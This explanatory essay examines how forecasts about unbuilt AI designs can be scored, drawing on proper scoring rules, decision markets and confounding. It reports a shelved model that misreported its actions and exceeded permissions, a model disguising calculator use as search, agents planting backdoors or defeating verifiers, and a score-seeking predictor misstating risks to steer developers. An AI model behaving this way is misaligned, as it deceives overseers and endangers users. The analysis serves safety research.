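# Scoring forecasts about AI designs that are never deployed

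## What it means to forecast the safety of a design that may never be built

An AI agent is a system that receives a goal, plans the steps towards it and carries them out with software tools, often without a person approving each one. Before committing to a particular design, a developer may want to know how likely the agent is to cause serious harm if deployed. A probability given before anyone knows the outcome is a forecast, and it could come from a panel of experts, a betting market or another AI system. The developer wants the forecast to help decide whether to go ahead, but that decision also determines whether anyone will ever find out if the forecast was right.

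The question matters most for plans in which a trusted predictor helps people design safe agents. One such plan is Scientist AI, a proposal for an AI that estimates probabilities and pursues no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes three uses for it: speeding up scientific research, checking the actions that other AI agents propose, and helping to build more capable AI more safely. For the third use, human scientists would ask the system whether it is possible at all to design an assuredly safe superintelligent agent and, if so, how. The paper favors a non-agentic adviser for this work because an untrusted agent might trick its users into building something that advances the agent's own goals, for example by proposing code with undetectable back doors. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* also lists designing safe agents as an eventual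 aim.

The procedure is already fairly concrete for individual actions. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) describe an agent that proposes to install a software patch. A predictor estimates the chances that the patch will repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness, and a separate layer of software compares those estimates with preset thresholds before letting the agent proceed. The developer's question has the same form, with "build and release this agent" in place of "install this patch". It is harder to check the answer to that question, because patches are numerous and their effects show up quickly, whereas a developer releases few agents and the harms of most concern are rare.

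The developer's reason to believe the predictor's number may lie partly in how the predictor is trained. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes never rewarding it for the consequences of its forecasts. But people usually believe a forecaster because of its track record, and a forecast about a design that is never built can't add to that record because there is no outcome to check it against.

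### Scoring a forecast when the outcome arrives

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number, with higher numbers for better forecasts. Chen, Kash and colleagues give the standard definition of a proper scoring rule in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*: whatever a forecaster believes, reporting exactly that belief gives them an expected score at least as high as any other report would. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

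Two strictly proper rules come up often. The logarithmic rule gives the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster assigned to the outcome that occurred. The quadratic rule gives twice that probability minus the sum of the squared probabilities assigned to all possible outcomes. If the only outcomes are harm and no harm, and the forecast probability of harm is *p*, the quadratic score is 1 − 2(1 − *p*)² if harm occurs and 1 − 2*p*² if it does not.

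Suppose a forecaster believes that a design has a 20% chance of causing harm. The expected quadratic score from reporting *p* is

0.2 × [1 − 2(1 − *p*)²] + 0.8 × [1 − 2*p*²] = 0.68 − 2(*p* − 0.2)².

The subtracted term vanishes only when *p* is 0.2, so the honest report has the highest expected score. The logarithmic rule leads to the same place (the figures below use natural logarithms):

| Report | Expected quadratic score | Expected logarithmic score |
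|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.635 | −0.640 |
| 20% (the true belief) | 0.680 | −0.500 |
| 40% | 0.600 | −0.592 |

Under both rules, a forecaster who believes the probability of harm is 20% expects the best score by reporting 20%. The rules differ on which misreport reduces the expected score more. Understating the risk as 5% is worse under the logarithmic rule, because the score is so low when harm does follow, while overstating it as 40% is worse under the quadratic rule.

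This result holds only if someone observes whether harm occurred and the chance of harm stays at 20% whatever number the forecaster announces. A forecast of tomorrow's rain meets both conditions, but a forecast about an agent design can fail either one.

Calibration is a separate standard that applies to a collection of forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if harm follows about 5% of the time after forecasts of 5%, about 40% after forecasts of 40%, and so on. If one design in ten causes harm, a forecaster who answers "10%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between designs.

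A forecast about a design is also a conditional forecast, meaning a probability for an outcome given that someone takes a stated option. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a project manager choosing between two software developers asks how likely each is to finish on time if hired. The manager hires one, and the other becomes an untaken option, so the forecast about that developer is never scored. Every design an AI company turns down is likewise an untaken option.

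### A hundred designs

Suppose a company asks a predictor how likely each of a hundred designs is to cause serious harm. It will build any design with a forecast below 10% and reject the rest. Twenty designs get forecasts of 5%, and the other eighty get forecasts of 10% or more, with an average of 40%. The company builds the twenty, and one of them causes serious harm.

One in twenty is 5%, so the record looks perfect. The average quadratic score is 0.905, which is the best that any single number, repeated for all twenty designs, could have achieved on those outcomes. (One event in twenty is thin evidence about the true rate even among the designs the company built.)

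The company has learned nothing about the other eighty designs. If the forecasts were right, about 32 of them would have caused harm, and the predictor did the company and everyone else a great service. If the true rate was instead 5%, the same as among the twenty, only about four were dangerous, and the company rejected about 76 sound designs on bad advice. If the true rate was 80%, about 64 were dangerous, and the predictor understated the risk by half, although the company would have rejected them anyway. The track record is the same in all three cases: twenty forecasts of 5%, one harm, and an average score of 0.905.

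Repeating the exercise with another hundred designs under the same rule would not help, because only designs with low forecasts would have outcomes. The forecasts determined which designs were built, so the designs without outcomes are far from a random sample of the hundred. A public incident can reveal a false reassurance, but a false alarm goes undetected because the design is never built.

### Missing, moved and slow outcomes

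The eighty rejected designs have no outcomes to score forecasts against. Even when a design is built, its outcome may not test the forecast. Suppose the predictor gives a design a 30% chance of causing harm. The company builds it anyway, but cuts off its internet access and has a person approve every payment it makes. Two years pass without harm. The forecast was for the agent as first specified, but the outcome comes from a more restricted one. The forecast may have been exactly right, and it certainly did some good, but it looks too high when scored against this outcome.

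In this case the forecast has changed the outcome. Such a forecast is called performative, because its release changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. Bengio and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI whose predictions about an election influence the result.

Rejecting a design can cause different scoring problems, depending on how the company words its question. Suppose the company asks how likely design 57 is to cause harm if it is built. Rejecting the design then leaves the forecast without an outcome. If the company instead asks how likely design 57 is to cause harm by the end of 2028, rejecting it makes the outcome "no harm", because a design that is never built can't cause any. A forecast of 40% then gets a quadratic score of 0.68, while a forecast of zero would have got the maximum of 1. The predictor loses points for a warning that led the company to reject the design,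 which is a good reason to ask the conditional question and accept the missing outcomes.

In the extreme case, the agent itself moves the outcome being forecast. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a short proof that this is possible. For any procedure that can examine any agent and always returns a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", someone could write an agent that runs the procedure on itself, then requests a dangerous program if the verdict is "safe" and only a harmless one if it is "unsafe", so the verdict is wrong either way. Keeping the verdict secret would not help, because the agent works it out for itself. The proof shows that no such procedure can be right about every possible agent. It does not show how often a developer would meet an agent like this, which has to contain a working copy of the procedure and act on the result, and it applies to yes-or-no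 verdicts, not probabilities.

Having to wait a long time for the outcome is a much smaller problem. A forecast that an agent will cause no serious harm within ten years takes ten years to score, but waiting is enough if the company releases the agent as described and the forecast does not change how anyone uses it.

OpenAI's forecasts about its models are of this ordinary kind. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. Automated graders then counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying to the user about the use of a tool. The team used these counts to forecast the rates after release. It fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the measurements from real use, but it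 did so after the model's release, following an update to the method. It tested the forecasts with a form of the logarithmic score.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several models. On the logarithmic score, however, the GPT-5.4 forecasts did not beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

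That error could be discovered because OpenAI released GPT-5.4. In the procedure Williams and colleagues describe, the forecasts can inform the decision to release a model, and the team repeats its measurements on real use only if the company releases it. If a forecast of bad behaviour stopped a launch, the team could therefore never check that forecast against real use. The method is also weak on the harms that would most worry a developer, since OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

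### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI was scrapping the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra (carried by CNA as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which assess whether a system does what people intend. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

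According to the Journal's full story, carried by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had and had not done. It also did worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, sometimes using outside tools even where that might be unsafe. It did better on what OpenAI calls "model laziness" and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. On balance, Jain judged it not reliable enough to release safely.

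That judgement contains a conditional forecast that nobody can now check. The forecast is that if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in its coding product Codex in October 2026, as planned, the model would have deceived users or exceeded its permissions often enough to make the release unsafe. The news reports give no probability for this. Even if OpenAI's staff wrote one down, there are no incidents to score it against, because the October release did not happen. People who thought the company too cautious and expected a launch without trouble can't check their forecast either.

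The claims about how the model behaved in tests are different because they can be checked for as long as OpenAI keeps the model. The company, or an outside evaluator with access, can rerun the tests to see whether GPT-6.1 Astra misreports its actions and exceeds its permissions more often than its predecessor, and whether it is less inclined to give up on a task. The tests only measure behavior in the laboratory, and the calculator-hacking forecast shows that a careful laboratory estimate can be far from the rate in real use. Still, a company that rejected a design on paper would have less evidence, because it would have no model to test.

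OpenAI may also hold numerical forecasts that it has not published. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, over more than 54,000 tasks in this simulation, GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many of the more serious warnings as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI made a similar forecast of how GPT-6.1 Astra would behave with the public, it has no public use of that model to compare the forecast with.

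A later model's safety record also cannot show whether an undeployed model would have been safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra. If that model goes a year without a serious incident, it could mean that GPT-6.1 Astra was dangerous and OpenAI fixed the fault in time, or that GPT-6.1 Astra was safe enough all along.

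## The case that scoring only built designs rewards dishonest forecasts

The missing outcomes of rejected designs can also affect what a predictor reports. A score-seeking predictor, meaning one that chooses its reports to raise its expected score, gains nothing from accuracy about a design that the developer is going to reject. Under some common scoring rules, it can raise its expected score by persuading the developer to reject the safer design.

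Othman and Sandholm (2010) worked out this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*. In their model, an expert states each option's probability of success. The decision-maker chooses an option by a decision rule, a fixed procedure for turning forecasts into a choice, and pays the expert according to the outcome. A decision rule is deterministic if the same forecasts always lead to the same choice. The most natural deterministic rule, which they call MAX, selects the option with the highest forecast probability of success. For an AI design, success can mean causing no serious harm after release.

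### Honesty about the rejected design earns nothing

Their first result is that no scoring rule can make honesty about every option strictly best if the decision rule is deterministic. In the proof, a developer builds whichever of two designs, A or B, gets the higher forecast of safety. Two predictors agree that A has a 70% chance of being safe, but the first believes that B has a 10% chance and the second believes that B has a 40% chance. If either reports honestly, the developer builds A.

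The score may depend on everything in the report, including the number for B, but it can use only A's outcome. Let *x* be the expected score from reporting "70% and 10%", and *y* the expected score from reporting "70% and 40%". The predictors agree about A, so they calculate the same *x* and *y*. Honesty is strictly best for the first predictor only if *x* is greater than *y*, and for the second only if *y* is greater than *x*, so no scoring rule can make honesty strictly best for both.

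The argument needs only two reports that lead to the same choice and differ only in their forecast for the design not chosen. Every deterministic rule allows such a pair. With three possible forecasts for each design, there are nine possible reports. If there were no such pair, the rule could choose A in at most one of the three reports that share a given forecast for A, so in at most three of the nine. By the same reasoning, it could choose B in at most three. That would leave at least three reports for which the rule chooses neither design, but it must always choose one.

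This result gives the predictor no reason to lie. If *x* and *y* are equal, the predictor is merely indifferent about what it reports for B, which is a weak basis for trusting the report. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) points out that paying an expert $5 whatever happens also makes honesty as good as any other report, but gives no incentive to be accurate.

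Othman and Sandholm therefore proposed an intermediate standard called quasi-strict, which Chen and Kash (2011) restated in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* to allow for ties. A scoring rule is quasi-strict for a decision rule if honesty never has a lower expected score than any other report, and always has a higher one than a report that is wrong about an option the decision-maker might then take. The developer can then rely on the forecast for the design it builds, but not on the forecasts for the designs it rejects. That would be enough for someone who only wants to pick the best design.

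### Talking the developer into the worse design

The usual scoring rules fail even the quasi-strict standard under MAX. The logarithmic and quadratic rules are symmetric, so a 70% forecast gets the same score when the design is safe as a 30% forecast gets when it is not. An honest forecaster therefore expects the same score for a design with a 90% chance of being safe as for one with a 10% chance, and the lowest score for one with a 50% chance, where the outcome is hardest to predict. MAX is meant to select the design most likely to be safe, but a symmetric rule gives the highest expected score to the design whose outcome is most predictable, and these can be different designs.

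In Othman and Sandholm's example, one option has a 0.5 chance of success and the other 0.25. The expert's score is 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If the expert is honest about both options, the decision-maker takes the first, and the expert's expected score is about 0.70. If the expert instead reports a chance below 0.25 for the first option and is honest about the second, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected score rises to about 0.756.

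*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) repeats the example with the negative squared error as the score. Reporting 0.2 for the first option raises the expected score from −0.25 to about −0.19. The paper also describes a forecaster who finds traffic jams on one highway hard to predict. The forecaster announces a terrible jam there, which sends every driver to a road that is easier to predict, and nobody finds out that the announcement was false.

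The same thing can happen with two AI designs:

| Design built | True chance that it is safe | Expected base-10 logarithmic score for an honest forecast of that design |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | −0.265 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.141 |

An honest predictor reports 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B, the developer builds A, and the predictor expects a score of −0.265. A score-seeking predictor can instead report 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B. The developer then builds B, which raises the predictor's expected score to −0.141 and the chance of serious harm from 30% to 90%. Over many such cases the predictor's record would still look excellent, because its only false forecasts are about designs that the developer rejects, which are never scored.

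The example depends on a developer building a design with a 10% chance of being safe, which few would do. When the chance of safety is above 50%, the expected score under a symmetric rule rises with that chance, so a predictor comparing a design with a 95% chance of being safe to one with a 99% chance has no reason to favor the worse one.

That reassurance no longer holds if the forecast also covers the kind of harm. Suppose design C is safe with probability 0.90 and could fail in any of ten equally likely ways, while design D is safe with probability 0.88 and could fail in only one way. The expected base-10 logarithmic scores for honest forecasts are about −0.241 for C and −0.159 for D. The predictor can therefore expect a higher score if it understates the safety of C so that the developer builds D, even though both designs are probably safe and C is safer.

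### A rule that pays for success

Othman and Sandholm found a rule that avoids this problem for a single expert under MAX. If the expert reports a probability *p* of success for the chosen option, the score is

*f*(*p*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)² after a success, and *g*(*p*) = −*p*² after a failure.

This is the squared-error penalty with a bonus of one point for success. If the expert believes that the chance of success is *q*, the expected score from reporting *p* is

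*q* × [1 − (1 − *p*)²] − (1 − *q*) × *p*² = *q*² − (*p* − *q*)².

The last term is zero when *p* equals *q*, so an honest report about the chosen option is best and gives an expected score of *q*², which rises with the chance of success. In the example with A and B, the predictor expects 0.49 if it reports honestly and the developer builds A, and at most 0.01 if the developer builds B. Exaggerating the safety of A as 0.9 would reduce the expected score to 0.45. The predictor now does best when it forecasts the safer design's safety accurately and the developer builds that design, although it can still report any number below 0.7 for B without lowering its expected score.

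Chen and Kash showed how to derive this rule from a general construction. They start with a strictly convex function that measures how desirable each option is, here the square of the option's chance of success. The decision-maker takes the option with the highest value, and the scoring rule makes an honest expert's expected score equal to that value. The same method works with more than two outcomes if expected utility replaces the chance of success.

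In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask more broadly which rules lead an expert to be honest about both the best action and its likely results. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), they find that the decision-maker can truthfully elicit only the expected utility of the recommended action. If a design is simply safe or unsafe, its chance of safety determines its expected utility, so the developer loses no information. If it could fail in several ways, the developer may learn how good the recommended design is overall without learning which failure to prepare for.

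The drawback of the rule is that it gives the predictor a stake in the outcome, something like a share in the project. Chen and colleagues suggest offering an adviser a percentage of the profit as a simple alternative to asking for forecasts. Such a stake works well as long as the developer measures success correctly. If the score depends on whether anyone reports serious harm, an unreported failure earns the predictor the same score as a safe design.

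### What a cancelled forecast pays

MAX always builds something, but a real developer can also build nothing. The forecast then has no outcome, and the developer has to decide what score the predictor gets. Any fixed score can give the predictor an incentive to seek rejection or approval, even zero, which seems neutral because it resembles returning a cancelled bet.

Suppose the developer considers one design at a time, builds it if the forecast chance of safety is at least 90%, and uses the base-10 logarithmic rule. If the predictor believes that a design is 95% safe and says so, the developer builds it and the predictor expects −0.086. If the predictor believes that a design is 70% safe, it can get the developer to build it only by exaggerating, and the least costly exaggeration is to report exactly 90%. The expected score is then −0.332. For a design that is 10% safe, the same exaggeration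 gives an expected score of −0.905. A score-seeking predictor compares these figures with the score for a cancelled forecast:

| Score for a cancelled forecast | 95% safe | 70% safe | 10% safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| −0.2 | Build | Reject | Reject |
| −0.5 | Build | Build | Reject |
| −1 | Build | Build | Build |

If forecasts about unbuilt designs score zero, the predictor has a reason to warn against all three designs, because any forecast short of certainty has a negative expected score if the developer builds the design. If they score −1, the predictor has a reason to call all three acceptable, including one that it gives a 90% chance of causing serious harm.

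The two pressures can balance. If a cancelled forecast scores −0.141, the expected score of an honest 90% forecast, the predictor does best by getting the developer to build designs that are more than 90% safe and reject the rest. But the right score for a cancelled forecast depends on the developer's threshold. If the developer raises the threshold to 99% and leaves the cancelled score at −0.141, the predictor gains by reporting 99% for any design that it believes is at least about 93% safe.

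Under the rule that rewards success, scoring cancelled forecasts at zero has the opposite effect. With the threshold back at 90%, a predictor that reports 90% for a design it believes is safe with probability *q* expects a score of 1.8*q* − 0.81, which is positive whenever *q* is above 0.45. It therefore has a reason to recommend even designs it believes have just under a 55% chance of harm. Under this rule, the balancing score for a cancelled forecast is 0.81.

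Even if the cancelled score is set correctly, the predictor gets the same score for a rejected design whether it reports 1% or 89%. The developer therefore learns only that the design fell short of the threshold, not by how much.

### Markets that pay for corrections

A developer could ask many forecasters instead of one. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which each option has its own prediction market and the prices guide the choice. The organizer cancels bets on options the decision-maker does not choose. In the version that Othman and Sandholm analyzed, each trader changes the current forecast and receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. A trader therefore profits only by improving the forecast for the option that the decision-maker chooses.

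Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a project manager who will hire whichever of two software developers looks more likely to finish on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance, but a trader believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. If the trader reports those beliefs honestly, the manager hires B and the trader earns nothing, because B's forecast was already 80%. If the trader instead corrects A's forecast and pushes B's below 70%, the manager hires A and the trader collects a reward for the correction, with an expected value of 0.02 under the quadratic rule. The trader loses nothing by lying about B, because the organizer cancels that market.

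A second example, from the 2014 article by Chen and colleagues, is closer to a safety warning. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, and the market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one-third. An honest warning about solar would lead the company to choose wind, and the trader would earn nothing, because the market pays for a correct warning about solar only if the company invests in solar. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and the trader expects to earn 2/9.

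The rule that pays for success does not solve this problem. Chen and Kash retell an example from Othman and Sandholm in which the market gives two options chances of success of 0.8 and 0.3, but a trader believes the true chances are 0.8 and 0.75. If the trader honestly reports 0.75 for the second option, the decision-maker still takes the first and the trader earns nothing. If the trader reports 0.81 instead, the decision-maker takes the second and the trader expects a profit. Later traders with the same beliefs have no incentive to correct the false figure. Othman and Sandholm showed that every scoring rule for MAX allows similar manipulation in a market.

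Chen and colleagues then proved more generally that a decision market can make honesty strictly best only if every option has some chance of being taken, whatever the final forecasts are. As in the proof with *x* and *y*, if an option has no chance, two traders who disagree only about that option expect the same payment from any given report, so their different honest reports can't both be strictly best. Choosing by lottery between the two best designs would not be enough, because the forecasts for a third design would still go untested.

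There are exceptions for a single expert, but Chen and colleagues show that they are rare. Any forecast that rules out an option must have another forecast arbitrarily close to it that gives every option some chance. They also doubt that the exceptions have any practical use. The general requirement is awkward even for the project manager, who would have to risk hiring the slower developer, which Chen and colleagues call not credible. An AI developer would have to risk building a design that its predictor had just described as dangerous.

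### Advice that arrives after the decision

Someone who disagrees with a rejection may also be unable to show that it was a mistake. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) studies a decision-maker and an adviser who each want an outside observer to judge them the better informed. In one version, the decision-maker accepts or rejects a new risky project each round. If the decision-maker acts first, no test based on an average score can reliably identify who is better informed. The adviser may know that a rejected project was worth accepting but can't prove it, because the observer never sees the project's results. A critic who thinks OpenAI should have released GPT-6.1 Astra is in the same position.

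The observer can do better if the adviser speaks first. The test then gives a score of zero whenever the decision-maker rejects a project. When the decision-maker accepts one, the difference between the project's result and the known value of rejection counts for or against the adviser. Over many rounds, this identifies the better-informed party. A developer that consults a predictor before deciding follows this order, but the test shows only who knows more, not whether each forecast was accurate.

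Testing people in this way can also make their decisions worse. Babichenko shows that when the two parties choose at the same time, a scoring test can still identify the better informed one. But with two options, no such test can also guarantee more than half of the benefit the decision-maker could have achieved by choosing well, and picking an option at random would already guarantee half.

### What the theorems assume

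These results have held up, and *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) still cites them to show that ordinary scoring fails when the decision-maker always follows the advice and sees only the chosen option's outcome. The experts in Othman and Sandholm's model, and in the work of Chen and Kash, want the highest expected score and know how the decision-maker will use their forecasts, but they care about the decision only because it affects their score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) addresses the different problem of an expert who wants a particular design built for other reasons.

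Even a score-seeking trader may have no reason to lie. Chen and Kash consider a trader who believes that the market will reach the right forecasts in the end, whatever that trader reports. Such a trader can't expect to change the decision, so an ordinary proper scoring rule is enough to make honesty the best strategy. The incentive to mislead is strongest for the last trader, or for a single predictor whose report determines the decision.

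The theorems do not show that every predictor lies. A predictor that simply reports its beliefs would give design A a 70% chance of being safe and get the lower expected score of −0.265. The theorems also do not show that training an AI system with a score makes it seek a high score. That depends on how training works, and answering it requires evidence from trained models.

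## Whether a forecast conditional on building measures the effect of building

A decision market can be unsafe to follow even if its traders are honest. Its prices are conditional forecasts, which give the chance of harm in the cases where the developer builds the design. But the developer wants to know how likely harm would be if it went ahead and built. The two probabilities differ when the decision to build depends on something that also bears on safety.

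The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight has argued since 2022 that this difference undermines futarchy, Robin Hanson's name for using decision markets to govern. Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he considered the problem from the start and that a sensible organizer can avoid it.

### Two probabilities of harm

Suppose a developer draws up 100 designs that look identical to outsiders. Half are sound and have a 2% chance of causing serious harm. The other half have a hidden flaw that raises the chance to 40%. The developer tests every design privately and builds only those that pass. Sound designs pass 90% of the time and flawed ones 10%.

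| | Designs | Expected harms if the developer built them all | Designs that pass | Expected harms among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50 | 1 | 45 | 0.9 |
| Flawed | 50 | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 21 | 50 | 2.9 |

Outsiders forecasting the chance of harm from one of these designs, given that the developer builds it, should answer 2.9 in 50, or 5.8%. If the developer built a design regardless of its test results, the chance would be 21%. Statisticians write the first probability as P(harm | build) and the second as P(harm | do(build)), where "do" means that someone intervenes to make the thing happen, whatever would otherwise have led to it.

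Both numbers are correct. The first suits a developer whose design has passed its tests. A board would be badly mistaken to treat it as a reason to skip the tests, since the number is low only because of them. The track record would not show the mistake, because about 5.8% of the designs the developer builds will cause harm, as forecast.

A conditional forecast can also make a decision's effect look worse than it is. In one of Dynomight's examples, the chair of Tesla's board considers firing Elon Musk. Firing him might be a sign that she had come to hate him enough to damage the company to hurt him. Traders could therefore expect a lower share price after a firing, even if they thought a new chief executive would do a slightly better job. Similarly, a company that releases an AI agent over its staff's objections may be careless about monitoring it.

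This can happen even when traders aren't missing any information. Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) imagines a market on whether North Korea will attack the United States with a nuclear weapon, depending on whether Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush becomes president. Everyone knows that there are seven equally likely scenarios. An attack comes in two of them, whoever is president, so the interventional probability is 2/7 for both candidates. But Clinton wins in three scenarios and Bush in four, with one attack in each group. The conditional probabilities are therefore 1/3 and 1/4, and voters who followed them would choose Bush for no good reason. The conditional probabilities differ because whether Kim Jong-un stays in power affects both the election and the risk of an attack.

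Advocates of decision markets still sometimes overlook the distinction. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) discusses Graham Platner, a candidate in Maine's Democratic primary. After a scandal, the market probability that he would drop out rose from 9% to 96%, while the Democrats' chance of winning the election rose from 54% to 63%. The post divides the 9-point gain by 0.87, the rise in the dropout probability, and estimates that Platner's candidacy was lowering the party's chance of winning by about 10 points. It acknowledges that this assumes the scandal didn't otherwise change the party's prospects. It then suggests that conditional contracts, with refunds if the condition fails, would have given cleaner estimates all along, and calls these "exactly what a decision maker needs".

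That last step needs more justification. When traders gave Platner only a 9% chance of dropping out, a contract conditional on his dropping out would have paid out mainly if something forced him out. A scandal bad enough to do that might also have hurt his replacement.

### Coins that the market chooses

One proposed remedy is to base the decision only on market prices, so that no private test or hidden motive can affect it. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* proposes that the government commit absolutely to choosing a president on the basis of the market, and reverse all trades on the candidate it does not choose. The post says this would work in theory. Dynomight disagrees, using an example with coins.

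A trader thinks a bent coin has a 40% chance of landing heads, so a contract that pays $1 on heads is worth $0.40 to the trader. Now suppose that after the sale, a laser scan and a computer simulation will establish the coin's true chance of heads, and the trader will get a refund if it is below 50%. The trader can now pay $0.50 without expecting to lose, because the bet goes ahead only if the chance of heads is at least 50%. If the trader thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, which still averages 40%, the contract is worth $0.60, because the bet goes ahead only if the chance is 60%.

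Dynomight then replaces the scanner with a market, so that the bet goes ahead only if other people's trading leaves the price above $0.50. If those traders know anything about the coin, their trading works like a weaker scanner. The first trader should therefore still pay more than $0.40, though Dynomight thinks probably less than ten cents more.

A developer could still use inflated prices if the best design had the highest price, but Dynomight's second example suggests that it might not. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is always heads and a 41% chance that it is always tails. The organizer will flip whichever coin has the higher price and cancel the bets on the other.

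Coin A is the better choice, but a trader may pay more for B because other people might find out whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, they will bid up the price, the organizer will flip it and the trader will win. If it always lands tails, they will bid the price down and the trader will get a refund.

### No payout can fix it

Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts would not solve the problem. In the proof, a trader pays *x* for a contract, the market closes at price *y*, and the outcome is *z*, such as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The payout *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*) can be any function, except that the trader gets *x* back if *y* is below a fixed threshold *c*.

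Consider two traders with different beliefs. They agree on the probability that the market will close below *c*, which is more than zero. They also agree on the joint probabilities of *y* and *z* if it closes at *c* or above. They disagree only about the outcome to expect if it closes below *c* and someone flips the coin anyway. For both traders, the expected payout is

*x* × P(*y* < *c*) + P(*y* ≥ *c*) × E[*f*(*x*, *y*, *z*) | *y* ≥ *c*].

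Every term is the same for both, so they will pay the same price for the contract, although they have different overall expectations of the coin. No payout function can therefore make traders always bid what they believe about the option itself. (Dynomight's first version assumed only that the traders agreed on the average outcome above the threshold. A reader pointed out that a payout could depend on more than the average, and Dynomight strengthened the assumption.)

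The theorem holds because no payment can depend on an outcome that nobody sees, which is also why Othman and Sandholm's proof about deterministic decision rules holds. But it covers only a single market with a fixed threshold. A developer comparing two designs would have two markets, and would need only the better design to have the higher price. Dynomight believes that the proof extends to a threshold set by the price in another market, but the extended proof would still concern what each price measures, not which price is higher. The theorem also assumes that the trader thinks a refund is possible. Someone who is certain that the bet will go ahead is trading in an ordinary prediction market and has every reason to bid their true belief.

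Some of Dynomight's readers based an objection on this last point. A trader can sensibly pay $0.45 for the bent coin in the hope that someone better informed will later push the price above $0.50. But whoever pushes it from $0.49 to $0.51 can't rely on that hope, because their own bid makes the flip happen. A trader who accidentally bids the price up to $0.51 with five minutes until the market closes, and still believes the coin has a 40% chance of heads, should sell.

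On this view, prices for options that are unlikely to win are unreliable, but the winner's price has to be acceptable to a trader who expects the bet to go ahead. Dynomight accepts that a trader who knows they are the last to bid should bid honestly, but worries that everyone would then wait until the final seconds. The objection seriously weakens the version of the argument in which traders rely only on one another. If nobody has or can get information about coin B, nobody has a reason to pay more than $0.59 for it.

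### Hanson's warning about hidden information

Hanson had been warning about a version of this problem for 25 years. In August 2000 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked him why early traders in a decision market should worry that later ones would know more, when this did not seem to be a worry in ordinary prediction markets. Hanson answered in *Re: Vote on Values, Bet on Beliefs* (2000) with the example of a company deciding whether to fire its chief executive. In his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, he stated the problem more generally and called it "decision selection bias". If traders think that the decision-maker will use information they lack, the prices may point to a choice that contradicts what the traders themselves know.

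*Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, works through the chief executive example. Traders are uncertain what the company's shares would be worth if it dumped the chief executive and what they would be worth if it kept them. The board knows both values and picks the option with the higher one. Each conditional price is therefore an average over only the cases where that option is better. In Hanson's example, these prices favor keeping the chief executive, although the traders' full information favors dumping them. Hanson deliberately constructed the example as a worst case, and he presents a range of other cases as evidence that such reversals are rare.

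Hanson argues that the conditional and interventional estimates differ only if the decision uses information that the prices lack. He therefore recommends that the organizer either let the market decide or get the decision-maker's information into the prices. Decision-makers could publish what they know, or they and their advisers could trade. The organizer should also set the time of the decision, tell the traders, and use prices from a short period just before it, so that traders don't worry that the decision will depend on newer information. Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass.

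The first remedy works well in the example with 100 designs. If the developer publishes its test results before trading starts, the price should imply a 5.8% chance of harm for a design that passed and about 36% for one that failed. These are also the chances of harm if the developer builds the design, provided nothing else affects both the decision and safety. In practice, though, a developer may not want to publish tests that reveal how to misuse a model, and an employee who trades on them may care more about the launch than about the winnings.

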